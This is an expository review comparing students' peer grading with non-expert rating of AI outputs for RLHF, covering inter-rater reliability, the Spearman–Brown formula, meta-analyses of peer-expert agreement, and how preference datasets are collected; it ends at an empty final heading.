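# Peer and Non-Expert Ratings Compared with Expert Marks: Reliability, Validity and Ways of Combining Scores

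## How students grade each other and how people rate AI outputs

In peer grading, students mark the work of other students on the same course. Educational researchers have studied it for more than forty years. Much of this research compares students' marks with expert marks, which are the scores a teacher, teaching assistant or subject specialist gives the same work. Results vary a good deal, but combining several students' marks often brings the grade close to the expert's.

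AI developers have a similar problem. They train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's judgements of which outputs are better. They need many of these judgements, and experts are scarce and expensive, so people with no specialist training do some of the rating. If students' combined marks are almost as good as their teacher's, paid raters' combined judgements of AI outputs might be almost as good as a specialist's. That depends on what made the students' marks good and on whether paid raters work under the same conditions.

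### One round of peer grading

*Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical round of peer grading in a human–computer interaction course on Coursera, a platform for massive open online courses (MOOCs). For each assignment, students submitted design work for a website. Before marking anyone else's work, a student had to assess a training submission correctly. The platform then gave each student five randomly chosen submissions to score against a rubric, a written set of criteria for awarding points. Course staff also marked one of the five so that researchers could compare the two sets of marks, but the students did not know this. Each submission that staff did not mark therefore got marks from four classmates.

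Graders and the students they graded did not see each other's names. The final grade was the median of the peer marks, which limits the effect of one careless marker. Students also graded themselves, and if their own grade was within five percentage points of the peer grade, they received the higher of the two. Two runs of the course produced 63,199 peer marks from about 7,200 students.

Other systems add steps. *Scaffolded writing and rewriting in the discipline* (Cho and Schunn, 2007) describes SWoRD, a web-based system for university courses that sends each draft to six classmates by default. The reviewers comment on the draft's flow, logic and insight before rating each from 1 to 7. Cho and Schunn chose that order because they thought it would make the ratings more valid. The software compares each reviewer's ratings with the average rating of the same papers, and gives less weight to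 reviewers whose ratings differ from it. The resulting accuracy score also counts towards the reviewer's own grade. Writers rate how helpful the comments were only after submitting their revision, because in an earlier version of SWoRD writers had rewarded reviewers who gave them generous marks. The same reviewers then mark the final draft.

In SWoRD, "accuracy" means agreement with other students, with no teacher involved. Cho and Schunn argue that because the papers are written for fellow students, the group's view is a fair approximation of the truth. They concede that this assumption would be more controversial for writing aimed at experts.

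Paul, Shah and colleagues (2025) reviewed 87 studies in *Optimizing Peer Grading*, about half from ordinary classrooms and half from MOOCs. Roughly 75% of the systems assigned reviewers at random, and about 21% used some measure of competence, such as past grades or accuracy on practice papers. The most common number of reviews per submission was three, followed by four and then five. Many researchers recommend three to five, because accuracy rises quickly with the first few reviewers and slowly after that, and students who have to do more than five reviews tend to rush them. In one course that used random assignment, three students received no reviews, although three classmates had been due to mark each submission. Some platforms avoid this by always handing out the submission with the fewest reviews so far.

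*Scaling Success* (Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2025), a companion review of 122 studies, found numerical scores in 95 papers and written comments in 62. Only 17 used rankings, where students put several submissions in order of quality, and 10 used simple categories such as yes or no. Some systems take the mean or median of the scores, while others weight the reviewers, most often by how well each one agrees with the rest. *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (2026) still lists practice grading, rubrics, anonymity and several reviewers per piece among the remedies for unfair or inaccurate marks.

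Teachers use peer grading mainly to reduce their workload. Cho and Schunn argue that instructors in large courses rarely set essays because they cannot read them all. In a MOOC with a hundred thousand students, no staff could mark everyone's essays, designs or mathematical proofs. Peer grading also has an educational purpose, because students who assess classmates' work see what the task requires and how else they might have approached it. In an experiment with 28 students, Cho and Schunn found that writers improved their drafts more after comments from six peers than after comments from one expert. However, a class can learn a lot from peer comments even when the peer marks are poor, and only the accuracy of the marks bears on whether non-experts can replace experts as raters.

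### From human choices to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This makes it fluent, but it also reproduces whatever was harmful or unhelpful in that writing. Developers correct this in several ways, the best known being reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, people rank different outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one person has judged the same outputs, the developers combine the judgements, for instance by majority vote. Third, they fit a reward model, a second model that learns to score any output in line with those judgements. Fourth, they train the language model to produce outputs that score higher.

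*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two steps in unusual detail. The team, at the chip maker NVIDIA, took prompts from real conversations between users and chatbots and had two different language models answer each one. Three to five people independently compared each pair of answers. They chose from six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could also reject both answers as invalid. Raters could search the web but not use a language model.

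To clean the data, the team then kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed most and averaged them, or discarded the pair if even those three differed too much. It did not train the reward model on pairs that came out as ties. About 40,000 comparisons remained.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until the answers people preferred tend to get higher scores. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into the chance that people prefer one answer to the other. The language model then writes new answers during training, and the reward model scores them without anyone needing to read them. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, but they depend on the same kind of judgement.

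Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use rule-based rewards instead of human raters. Other tasks still need human raters. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, where no program can verify whether the plot works.

### Who does the rating now

The first general collections of preference data, in 2022 and 2023, came from crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks through online platforms) and volunteers, with limited quality control. Crowdworkers still rate AI outputs. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 refers to workers whom the company engages through "data work platforms" to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing.

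But much of the hiring has moved towards specialists. NVIDIA's collection used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Judging science questions required a relevant degree, and judging code required experience as a software engineer. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits raters, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). It advertises for investment bankers, astronomers and lawyers, among others, and the contractors grade AI work with detailed rubrics, much as students grade each other. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes contractors with software engineering backgrounds who compared code from two models and picked the one they preferred, without knowing which versions they were judging.

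Two well-known collections from 2023 used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a rater in place of people, although GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines people and AI, using trusted human labels to guide language models that do the labelling at scale. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) claims that existing reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so that only the best human annotations still improve them. Wang and colleagues point out that the leading labs were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. This is decent evidence that specialists are worth paying for, but it doesn't support the use of non-experts.

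The number of people who judge each item varies and may often be one. MultiPref, a research collection of 10,461 comparisons, has four judgements of each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to test a way of training reward models and kept one of the four judgements at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". That is a passing remark, not a survey of company practice, but it comes from people who work with such data. Collections that exist to test reward models, where a wrong label does more harm, tend to use more judgements. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students in computer science each judged every item, and the team discarded the items on which their preferences conflicted. If a single judgement is normal in training data, then that data often lacks the step that most improves peer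 marks, which is combining several of them.

### The two settings compared

| | Peer grading | Rating AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Students on the same course | Crowdworkers, paid specialists, AI systems |
| What they know | They have studied the material and usually attempted the same task | Anything from no training in the subject to a doctorate |
| What they gain | Feedback, practice, sometimes credit for careful marking | Pay |
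| How many items each person sees | Usually three to six per assignment | From a few to hundreds |
| How many people judge each item | Usually three to five | Often one; three to five in the more careful collections |
| Usual form of judgement | A score on a rubric, with comments | A choice between two outputs |
| Use of the result | A grade for one student | Training data for a model |

Students and AI raters differ in how well they know the task. Peer raters are novices, but they have attended the same lectures and just spent a week or two on the assignment they are marking. Piech and colleagues found that students who scored well were also somewhat more reliable markers, which suggests that being able to do the task helps in judging it. A crowdworker may have to rate a tax answer, then a poem, then a piece of code, and may never have tried to write any of them. But a specialist whom a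 company has matched to the topic probably knows more than any student in the class. The comparison with peer graders is therefore most doubtful for the cheapest raters, where a justification would be most useful.

The workloads differ as well. MultiPref's 227 raters made an average of about 184 judgements each, counting all four judgements per comparison. The average for NVIDIA's collection is about 19, counting only the three ratings kept for each pair. Some of Mercor's contractors work 40 hours a week or more. Long rating runs can tire people, but they also give a developer far more evidence for spotting a careless rater than a teacher gets from five marks.

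Developers can also discard a pair of outputs when raters disagree about it, and they lose little by doing so. A teacher has to give every student a mark, even when classmates disagree about the essay. Discarding pairs makes AI ratings look more consistent than peer marks, but the discarded pairs are likely to include hard ones, where an expert's opinion would have been most useful.

Peer marks and preference labels also differ in how they are used. A wrong peer mark harms one student, who can complain to the teacher, whereas preference labels are used to train a reward model that then scores outputs no human rater has seen. If many labels are wrong in the same direction, the reward model can learn the error as though it were a standard of quality.

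### The inference from classrooms to AI rating

Comparing raters with experts makes sense only where experts are the right standard. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play: extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence about some fact, or having a kind of authority as representatives of the public. If a company wants to know what most people find offensive, a representative sample of ordinary people is the right source, and a specialist's opinion carries no extra weight. The argument from peer grading applies to questions such as whether a proof is valid or a medical answer is sound, where one output is better than another and an expert is more likely to know which.

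For questions of that kind, the argument runs as follows:

1. In classrooms, the combined marks of several peer raters follow expert marks closely.
2. They do so because certain conditions hold there, such as what the raters know, what they gain from rating carefully, and how much the pieces of work differ in quality.
3. The same conditions hold when non-experts rate AI outputs.
4. Therefore the combined ratings of non-experts can stand in for expert ratings of AI outputs.

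Research on students can test the first two premises without any data from AI. The third needs evidence from ratings of AI outputs, and it could easily be true for one task and false for another. For example, a crowdworker who can tell a clear letter from a muddled one may be unable to judge a proof.

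## Reliability: how far raters agree with one another

Reliability is how far raters agree with one another, whether or not they agree with an expert. Single-rater reliability is how consistently one rater's scores match those of another rater from the same pool, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability of the average is how consistently the mean of several raters' scores would match the mean from another group of the same size. The reliability of the average is usually much higher, so the same marks can appear to have poor or excellent reliability depending on which figure a researcher reports.

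Validity is how closely the marks follow expert marks. Older research often confused it with reliability, and Cho, Schunn and Wilson (2006), in *Validity and Reliability of Scaffolded Peer Assessment of Writing*, note that some researchers had reported validity as reliability. Two of the earlier studies they reviewed found that peer marks barely followed the teacher's, with correlations of 0.22 in geography and 0.29 in electrical engineering. Neither study measured reliability, so nobody can tell whether the students were looking for the wrong things or disagreed with one another. The difference matters because more raters per paper would have helped only with disagreement.

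### The intraclass correlation

An ordinary correlation needs two raters who have marked the same papers. In peer grading each student marks a different handful, so researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which splits the variation in a set of marks into parts. Some of it comes from differences between the papers (V_papers), and some from raters being more or less severe overall (V_raters). The rest is noise (V_noise), as when one rater happens to like a particular paper more than the others do. Single-rater reliability is the share that comes from the papers, and it has two common versions:

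Consistency = V_papers / (V_papers + V_noise)

Exact agreement = V_papers / (V_papers + V_raters + V_noise)

If one rater always gives a point less than another, the two are perfectly consistent but never agree exactly. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that this difference in severity matters little when selecting the highest-rated and lowest-rated faces, but a lot when selecting every face above a fixed score. Likewise, severe markers are less of a problem for a teacher who only ranks students than for one who fails everybody below 50%.

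Cho and colleagues made up a small example, in which five reviewers and an instructor mark the same five papers out of 7.

| | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Writer 4 | Writer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Reviewer 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Reviewer 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Reviewer 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Mean of reviewers | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
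| Instructor | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Here V_papers is about 1.30, V_raters 0.70 and V_noise 0.87, so consistency is 0.60 and exact agreement is 0.45. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them is a sign of bias. The gap here comes mostly from Reviewer 3, whose marks average 6.4, and Reviewer 4, whose marks average 3.8.

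Both versions also depend on how much the papers differ. If the five papers had been nearly equal in quality, V_papers and the ICC would both have been close to zero, even if the reviewers had been just as careful.

### What averaging does

Suppose k raters mark each paper and the teacher takes the mean. The differences between papers stay as they were. The noise partly cancels, and if the raters' errors are independent, its variance falls to V_noise / k. The reliability of the average is then:

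R_k = V_papers / (V_papers + V_noise / k)

To write this in terms of single-rater reliability, r, multiply the top and bottom by k and divide both by V_papers + V_noise. The top becomes k·r and the bottom becomes k·r + (1 − r), which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

R_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.34, the combined ratings of three raters have a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61. Four raters give 0.67 and six give 0.76. Further gains require many more raters. Ten give 0.84, and it takes eighteen to reach 0.90.

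Researchers who build datasets for language software often average several people's ratings but report only the reliability of a single person's. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue that this makes the data look less reliable than it is. They twice repeated the data collection for WordSim-353, a set of ratings of how similar pairs of words are, and found that the reliability of the average was nearly the same whether they measured it directly or calculated it. A developer who collects four judgements of each comparison but trains on only one should quote the single-rater figure, because the figure for the average would overstate the reliability of the training data.

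### Peer marks in sixteen courses

Cho and colleagues measured both kinds of reliability for 708 students in 16 courses at four universities. Seven courses were in cognitive psychology, and the others ranged from history to rehabilitation. The students wrote papers of 5 to 15 pages and marked each other's work through SWoRD, with three, four or six reviewers per paper.

These students had a good deal of help, or scaffolding. The rubric described every point on each seven-point scale in a sentence. For logic, a paper earned 7 if all its arguments were strongly supported and free of flaws, 6 if one argument fell short or had a fairly minor flaw, and 4 if one or two points had major flaws or no support. The software scored each reviewer's accuracy by checking whether they ranked the papers in a similar order to their classmates, whether they marked too high or too low, and whether they spread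 their marks too widely or too narrowly. Writing and reviewing together typically made up about 40% of the course grade.

Individual students did not agree very well with one another. Single-rater reliability averaged 0.34 in the undergraduate courses, ranging from 0.20 to 0.47. It averaged 0.39 in the four graduate courses, but the difference was far from statistically significant. For comparison, Cho and colleagues cite an average of 0.27 for academics who review journal manuscripts. The students' higher averages don't prove that they are better judges, because professional researchers' manuscripts may well differ less in quality than a class's essays do, and this alone would lower the reviewers' figure.

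The averages were much more reliable than single ratings. Their reliability was 0.78 in the 11 courses with six reviewers per paper and 0.55 in the five courses with three or four. The number of reviewers explains only part of this gap, since at a single-rater reliability of 0.34, the average of three or four reviewers should have reached 0.61 to 0.67. Working backwards through the formula gives a reliability of only about 0.23 to 0.29 for individual reviewers in those five courses, against about 0.37 in the other 11.

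These figures measure consistency and ignore differences in reviewers' severity. Each paper had a different set of reviewers, so a severe reviewer lowered the marks of only the papers they reviewed. The reliability of plain averages would therefore be somewhat lower than these figures. SWoRD reduces this problem by weighting reviewers.

To test validity, Cho and colleagues obtained an instructor's marks for five of the courses. The average peer marks followed the instructor's closely, and graduate students' marks did so no more closely than undergraduates'. In two of the courses, a writing expert also marked all the papers, and the students' averages matched the instructor's marks about as well as the expert's did. Comparing students with an expert is a fair test because two qualified markers don't agree perfectly either, but it was done in only two courses. Some of the instructors were paid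 to mark during the summer break, and Cho and colleagues suspect that the match would have been weaker with instructors who were not paid for it.

In their abstract, Cho and colleagues conclude that the combined ratings of "at least 4 peers" are highly reliable and as valid as an instructor's, but their results don't support the number four. They describe the averages from three or four reviewers as "middling" and call only those from six "excellent". All five courses in which they tested validity used six reviewers. *Students' perceptions about peer assessment for writing* (Kaufman and Schunn, 2010) nevertheless cites the study as showing that four peers are as reliable and valid as one instructor.

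### Why students distrust the same marks

Students often think peer marks are arbitrary, even in courses where the averages are reliable. Cho and colleagues' explanation is that a student sees only the handful of marks on their own paper, while a teacher can look at the whole class's marks.

In the example above, Writer 4 received 4, 5, 7, 2 and 6. The mean of 4.8 is close to the instructor's 5, but the individual marks have a standard deviation of 1.9, compared with 1.2 for the five papers' average marks. To Writer 4, the choice of reviewer therefore seems to matter more than the quality of the paper. Writer 5 has a similar complaint. Writer 3's reviewers agreed with each other fairly well, but their mean was 5.4 and the instructor gave the paper 4. Three of the five students therefore have grounds to call the marking unreliable or wrong, although the teacher sees average marks with a reliability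 of 0.88 and a correlation of 0.89 with the instructor's marks.

The real courses were similar. In three-quarters of them, the marks on a typical paper varied more than average quality varied from paper to paper. Reviewers disagreed most about middling papers, probably because very good and very bad papers sit at the ends of the scale, where there is less room to disagree. Average students therefore had the most reason to doubt their marks.

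Cho and colleagues calculated this "student view" from the marks themselves and interviewed only 15 students. Kaufman and Schunn describe it as though the students had rated the process poorly, but the students had not been asked to rate it. In Kaufman and Schunn's own survey, however, belief in the fairness of peer assessment dropped significantly among 84 students in one course after they took part in it.

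The students are right about single marks, because at a reliability of 0.34, about two-thirds of the variation in one reviewer's marks is noise, even before counting differences in how severely reviewers mark.

### How many raters are worth having

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain in reliability from adding raters, but it holds only if each rater is as careful as before. In a class, more reviews per paper usually means more reviews per student, and tired students may rush.

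Cho and Schunn, in *Finding an optimal balance between agreement and performance* (2018), studied 248 undergraduates in three psychology courses. Single-rater reliability was only 0.26. They calculated that a paper needs at least four raters for the average to reach 0.60, which they took as the acceptable level, though four raters give 0.58 and five give 0.64. Students reported that marking took about an hour per paper, or 12 hours for the drafts and final versions of six papers.

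Every student in this study was assigned six papers to review, so it doesn't test whether students become less careful as their workload grows, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Papers ended up with between two and eight raters because some students failed to submit a paper or skipped their reviews. The reliability curve comes from the formula, but Cho and Schunn did observe that writers improved their drafts most with about six reviewers and less with seven or eight, possibly because they had too many comments to deal with.

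With a small group of raters, it's also hard to know whose mark to distrust. If five raters give 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7, no mark stands out. If only the raters who gave 4, 6 and 7 had marked the paper, the 4 might look like a mistake. Cho and Schunn estimated that about 3% of marks were true outliers, but with three raters per paper their statistical test flagged far more than that. This is a reason to be cautious about cleaning AI preference data by dropping a judgement because it differs from two or three others.

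Tong, Schunn and Wang (2022), in *Why increasing the number of raters only helps sometimes*, varied the workload. They studied 181 master's students in an English course at a Chinese university. For each assignment, a student had between three and nine classmates' pieces to mark, chosen at random. The tasks, from easiest to hardest, were checking a dictation against a transcript, judging how well someone had imitated a recording, and marking a short essay for ideas, language and organisation. The instructor also marked every piece. Students had one lecture on each rubric, and nothing depended on how accurately they marked.

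The effect of workload depended on the task:

| Task | Reliability of the average, as workload rose | Match with the instructor, as workload rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Very high throughout | Very high throughout |
| Oral imitation | Rose | Rose in relative terms |
| Essay | Rose from fair to almost perfect | Fell |

Students who marked eight or nine essays agreed with each other more than students who marked three or four, both as single raters and when their marks were averaged. Surprisingly, their marks were also further from the instructor's. Because each student marked more essays, each essay also had more raters, which should have brought the average closer to the instructor's mark. The harm from the extra work must therefore have outweighed that benefit.

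Tong and colleagues suggest that busy students look only for obvious faults, so they agree about those but miss the subtler problems that the instructor sees. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, for example by checking which faults the students mentioned in their comments. The evidence that validity fell is also weaker than it first appears. The drop in exact agreement with the instructor was statistically significant, but busy students could have caused it by marking everyone more generously. The drop in correlation, which generosity alone would not explain, did not meet the study's strict threshold.

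They recommend three or four reviews per student as the safest choice. Paul and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy improved a lot up to five raters, moderately from five to eight, and only slightly from eight to nineteen. For a class, four to six raters seems sensible. Six suits work that counts for a lot of marks and is quick to read, and fewer suits work that is long and difficult.

Developers have more freedom because they can hire more raters, so they can collect six judgements of each output and still keep each rater's workload low. In practice they often collect few judgements of each output and give each rater many to make. If nine short essays are enough to make students rate superficially, a run of nearly two hundred comparisons might do the same to paid raters, although people who rate for a living may cope better.

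### Perfect agreement on the wrong thing

Low reliability limits validity, because marks that are mostly noise can't closely match an expert's. In the standard theory, the correlation with expert marks can be no higher than the square root of the reliability, so an average with a reliability of 0.55 can have a correlation of at most 0.74. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, however. If every rater scored answers purely by length, they would agree perfectly and reliability would be 1, even if length had nothing to do with quality.

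Milder cases are harder to spot, because the ICC counts anything that raters agree on as a real difference between the items. Suppose two pools of raters both have a single-rater reliability of 0.5, but everything the first pool agrees on is quality, while half of what the second agrees on is quality and the other half is length, which is unrelated to quality. With ten raters per item, the average rating from either pool has a reliability of 0.91, but the first pool's average correlates at 0.95 with true quality and the second's at only 0.67. Using more raters from the second pool could never raise that correlation above 0.71. A developer could tell the pools apart only by comparing some of their ratings with an expert's.

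## Validity: how closely peer marks follow expert marks

Researchers have compared students' marks with teachers' marks in more than a hundred studies. They usually report the result as a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of marks rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation is between 0.6 and 0.7. Whether that is good depends on how well two teachers would have agreed about the same work.

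### Three meta-analyses

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and looks for features of the studies that go with higher or lower results. In a widely cited one, Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000) covered 48 studies of peer marking in higher education between 1959 and 1999 and found a mean correlation of 0.69 between peer and teacher marks. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Peer assessment in the digital age*, combined 69 studies from 1999 onwards, because computer-assisted peer assessment began to spread around then, and found an average correlation of 0.63. Sanchez and colleagues (2017) studied school pupils in grades 3 to 12, roughly ages 8 to 18, and found a correlation of 0.68.

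Guest and Riegler, in *Knowing HE standards*, point out that the correlation between peer and expert marks ran from −0.19 to 0.98 in the studies that Li and colleagues collected. Some of this variation is due to chance. In a class of 20 where the true correlation was 0.63, a researcher could easily get anything from 0.26 to 0.84. Li and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates how much variation to expect from chance in each study and how much real variation is left, and they found a lot of real variation. Zhang, Schunn and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in the reliability and validity of peer assessment*, note that the average correlations for different kinds of peer assessment ranged from 0.33 to nearly 0.86.

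The overall average is therefore a poor predictor for any particular course. It may also be too high, since researchers who study peer marking probably set it up more carefully than a busy teacher would, and the average on one large online platform is lower.

Li and colleagues' meta-analysis still appears to be the latest on validity in universities. The University of Pittsburgh's reading list for teachers, *Learning From Peer Feedback and Peer Assessment*, cites it as the main evidence that peer marks are accurate. The newer meta-analyses on the list are about whether students learn from peer assessment. The list also describes peer assessment as generally valid "at all grade levels, in all disciplines" if the rubric is clear. This claim is broader than Li and colleagues' findings, in which agreement depended on both the level and the subject.

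### What goes with closer agreement

Ashenafi (2015), in *Peer-assessment in higher education*, summarises the features that went with closer agreement in Falchikov and Goldfinch's studies. Peer marks were closer to the teacher's when students gave an overall judgement based on criteria they understood well, and when they had helped to define those criteria. Agreement was also closer for academic work than for professional practice, such as performance on a hospital placement, and it was sometimes weaker in medical subjects. Better-designed studies found closer agreement, so poor research design did not produce the high average.

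Li and colleagues found nine features that made a statistically significant difference:

| Feature | Closer agreement | Weaker agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Paper | Computer |
| Subject | Other subjects | Medical or clinical |
| Level | Graduate | Undergraduate or school |
| Work marked | One student's | A group's |
| Matching of markers to work | Random | Not random |
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory |
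| Names | Known | Hidden |
| What markers provide | Scores and comments | Scores only |
| Criteria | Markers helped to develop them | Markers had no part in them |

The two reviews agree about medicine and about involving students in the criteria. They disagree about course level, which made no difference in the older studies. That may be because few of those studies, only 11 by Nulty's (2011) count, involved first-year students.

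The table compares different courses, which differed in many ways at once, so it doesn't show that changing one feature of a course would bring peer marks closer to expert marks. Graduate students, for example, are a selected group, so Zhang and colleagues warn that their better marking may not come from extra years of study. Students who volunteer to mark are probably keener than those who have to. A small graduate seminar is also more likely than a huge first-year course to have students mark on paper, let them know each other's names and give them a say in the criteria, so several rows of the table could partly reflect the difference between these two kinds of course.

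Such comparisons can be misleading about the effect of adding markers. Falchikov and Goldfinch found no benefit from having several students mark each piece, and if anything agreement was weaker with more markers. Li and colleagues found no improvement beyond six. Yet averaging removes noise, so more markers should help unless something else gets worse. Tong and colleagues suggest that the number of markers was confounded with the difficulty of the task, because teachers avoid asking for many reviews of complicated work. Their experiment avoided this problem by assigning workloads at random.

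It would also be risky to act on the table's result for anonymity. Guest and Riegler suspect that students take marking less seriously when nobody knows who they are. They still kept their own study anonymous, because some students were uncomfortable with being identified, and offered bonus marks for accuracy as an incentive instead.

The advantage of overall judgements is partly statistical. When a student marks an essay separately for its thesis, evidence and organisation, some marks will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel when the marks are added up. Sealey (2013), in *Peer Assessing in Higher Education*, describes a comparison in which tutors and peers gave similar total scores but the same mark on only 18% of the individual criteria. Peers marked higher than the tutor 56% of the time and lower 26%. A teacher can therefore ask for separate marks, which give the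 writer more information, and still get a fairly accurate total, though an accurate total doesn't show that the separate marks are right.

### What a correlation of 0.63 means

A common way to interpret a correlation is to square it. At 0.63, peer marks account for about 40% of the variation in teachers' marks, which sounds poor. Another way is to take two pieces of work at random and ask how often the peers and the expert would put them in the same order. If the marks follow a normal distribution, the answer is:

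Share of pairs in the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from simple geometry. The expert and the peers agree on the order of two essays if the difference between the essays' expert marks has the same sign as the difference between their peer marks. If marks are normally distributed, each pair of essays can be drawn as a point in a plane that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. One line through the centre separates the pairs where the expert prefers the first essay from those where the expert prefers the second, and another line does the same for the peers. The cosine of the angle between the lines is r. The peers and the expert disagree only about pairs in the two wedges between the lines.

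At r = 0.63, the angle whose cosine is r is 51 degrees, so peer and expert marks disagree about the order of about 51/180 of the pairs, or 28%, and agree on the other 72%.

| Correlation with the expert | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.63 | 72% |
| 0.69 | 74% |
| 0.90 | 86% |

Guessing which of two pieces of work the expert marked higher would be right half the time, so even a respectable correlation between peer and expert marks leaves a lot of disagreement, mainly on pairs the expert marked similarly. With a correlation of 0.63, peers would agree with the expert on about 87% of pairs whose expert marks are two standard deviations apart, but only 61% of pairs half a standard deviation apart.

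Measuring agreement by pairs makes it easier to compare students with people who rate AI outputs, since those raters usually choose between two answers. An average peer-grading study implies that students and experts would agree on 72% of random pairs of essays, so raters who agree with specialists on 72% of comparisons do as well as students. This comparison is fair only if the two answers differ as much in quality as two random essays do.

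### Getting the order right and getting the mark right

A correlation between peer and expert marks, like the consistency version of the ICC, is not affected by a general tendency to mark high or low. Comparing the average marks shows this tendency, but the averages can match even when the peer marks for most students are wrong.

Guest and Riegler asked 110 second-year economics students at Aston University in Birmingham to each mark one classmate's 1,500-word essay, using the same criteria as the tutors. Students got three bonus marks if the mark they gave was within three percentage points of the tutor's. On average the peers gave 56.4% and the tutors 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation between peer and tutor marks was 0.51. The gap between the two marks had a standard deviation of 10.9 points, and peer marks ranged from 32 points below the tutor's to 26 above.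 If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, more than a third of the essays got a peer mark over 10 points away from the tutor's, which is the width of a whole degree class at a British university.

The same students also marked their own essays. These self-marks were too generous by 3.1 points on average, a larger average error than in their marks for classmates. But the gaps between self-marks and tutor marks had a standard deviation of only 7.7, and the two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.65. Comparing only the averages would make students seem better at judging their classmates than themselves.

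Each essay in this study had only one peer marker, and using several would have reduced the scatter. The type of work also matters. Guest and Riegler cite an older study of laboratory reports in which peer and expert marks had a correlation of 0.89 and their averages differed by less than half a point. In another study, of essays by 80 accounting students, peers gave an average mark of 63.1% and the tutor gave 56.8%.

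Tong and colleagues likewise found that students reproduced their instructor's ranking better than the instructor's exact marks. They note that a teacher can correct a general tendency to mark high or low by grading a few benchmark pieces or adjusting the whole class's results. Errors that differ from essay to essay are much harder to correct.

A developer who trains a reward model on choices between two answers only needs to know which one is better. Marking both too generously by the same amount doesn't change their order. For this purpose, the correlation between peer and teacher marks matters more than the sometimes large gaps between them.

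### How well teachers agree with one another

All these studies treat the teacher's mark as correct. But if another teacher would have given an essay a different mark, some of the disagreement between peers and the teacher comes from the teacher. Guest and Riegler note that many studies have found large differences between the marks that tutors give the same essay.

There is no settled figure for how well teachers agree. Three papers co-written by the psychologist Christian Schunn cite Cho and colleagues' 2006 study of sixteen courses but take quite different figures from it. Zhang and colleagues write that two instructors' ratings of writing often correlate at only about 0.3. Schunn, Godley and DeMartino, in *The Reliability and Validity of Peer Review of Writing in High School*, treat a reliability of 0.40 as common among teachers. Tong and colleagues describe levels of 0.6 to 0.7 as similar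 to the reliability of a single instructor's scores.

Researchers use the correlation between instructors' marks to judge how good peer marks are. Zhang and colleagues call a correlation of 0.3 between peers and instructors acceptable and anything above 0.5 excellent because, they argue, instructors' marks correlate no more strongly with each other. If instructors' marks actually correlate at 0.6 or 0.7, a correlation of 0.5 between peers and instructors is not excellent by that standard.

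The effect of unreliable marks on a correlation can be calculated. Suppose that peers and teachers are judging exactly the same quality and that each adds some independent noise. The only thing their marks have in common is the real variation in quality, V_quality, so the highest correlation they can reach is:

V_quality / √((V_quality + V_peer noise) × (V_quality + V_expert noise))

The reliability of the peers' average, R_peers, is V_quality / (V_quality + V_peer noise), and R_expert has the same form. The expression therefore simplifies to:

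Highest possible correlation = √(R_peers × R_expert)

With six peer markers whose individual reliability is 0.34, the reliability of their average mark, R_peers, is 0.756. If the teacher's reliability is 0.60, which is an assumption, the ceiling on the correlation between peer and teacher marks is √(0.756 × 0.60), or about 0.67, even if students judge quality exactly as teachers do. The meta-analyses' average correlations of 0.63 to 0.69 would then be about as high as possible.

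The formula also gives a rough check on the figures for teachers. If a teacher's reliability were 0.3, the ceiling would be 0.48, well below the averages researchers have found. A correlation of 0.63 with peer marks of this reliability would require a teacher reliability of at least 0.53. So 0.3 is probably too low for the typical teacher in these studies, although it may be right for some kinds of writing.

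Peer agreement with a teacher can sometimes exceed the ceiling, because students who have spent a term in a class know what their teacher likes. If they reward a clear topic sentence because their teacher always does, they will agree with that teacher more closely than a teacher from another university would. This is arguably fine for a grade in that course, but it makes the agreement less useful for judging whether non-experts can replace experts in general. Paid raters who have never met the specialist don't have this advantage.

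### A near match or a partial one

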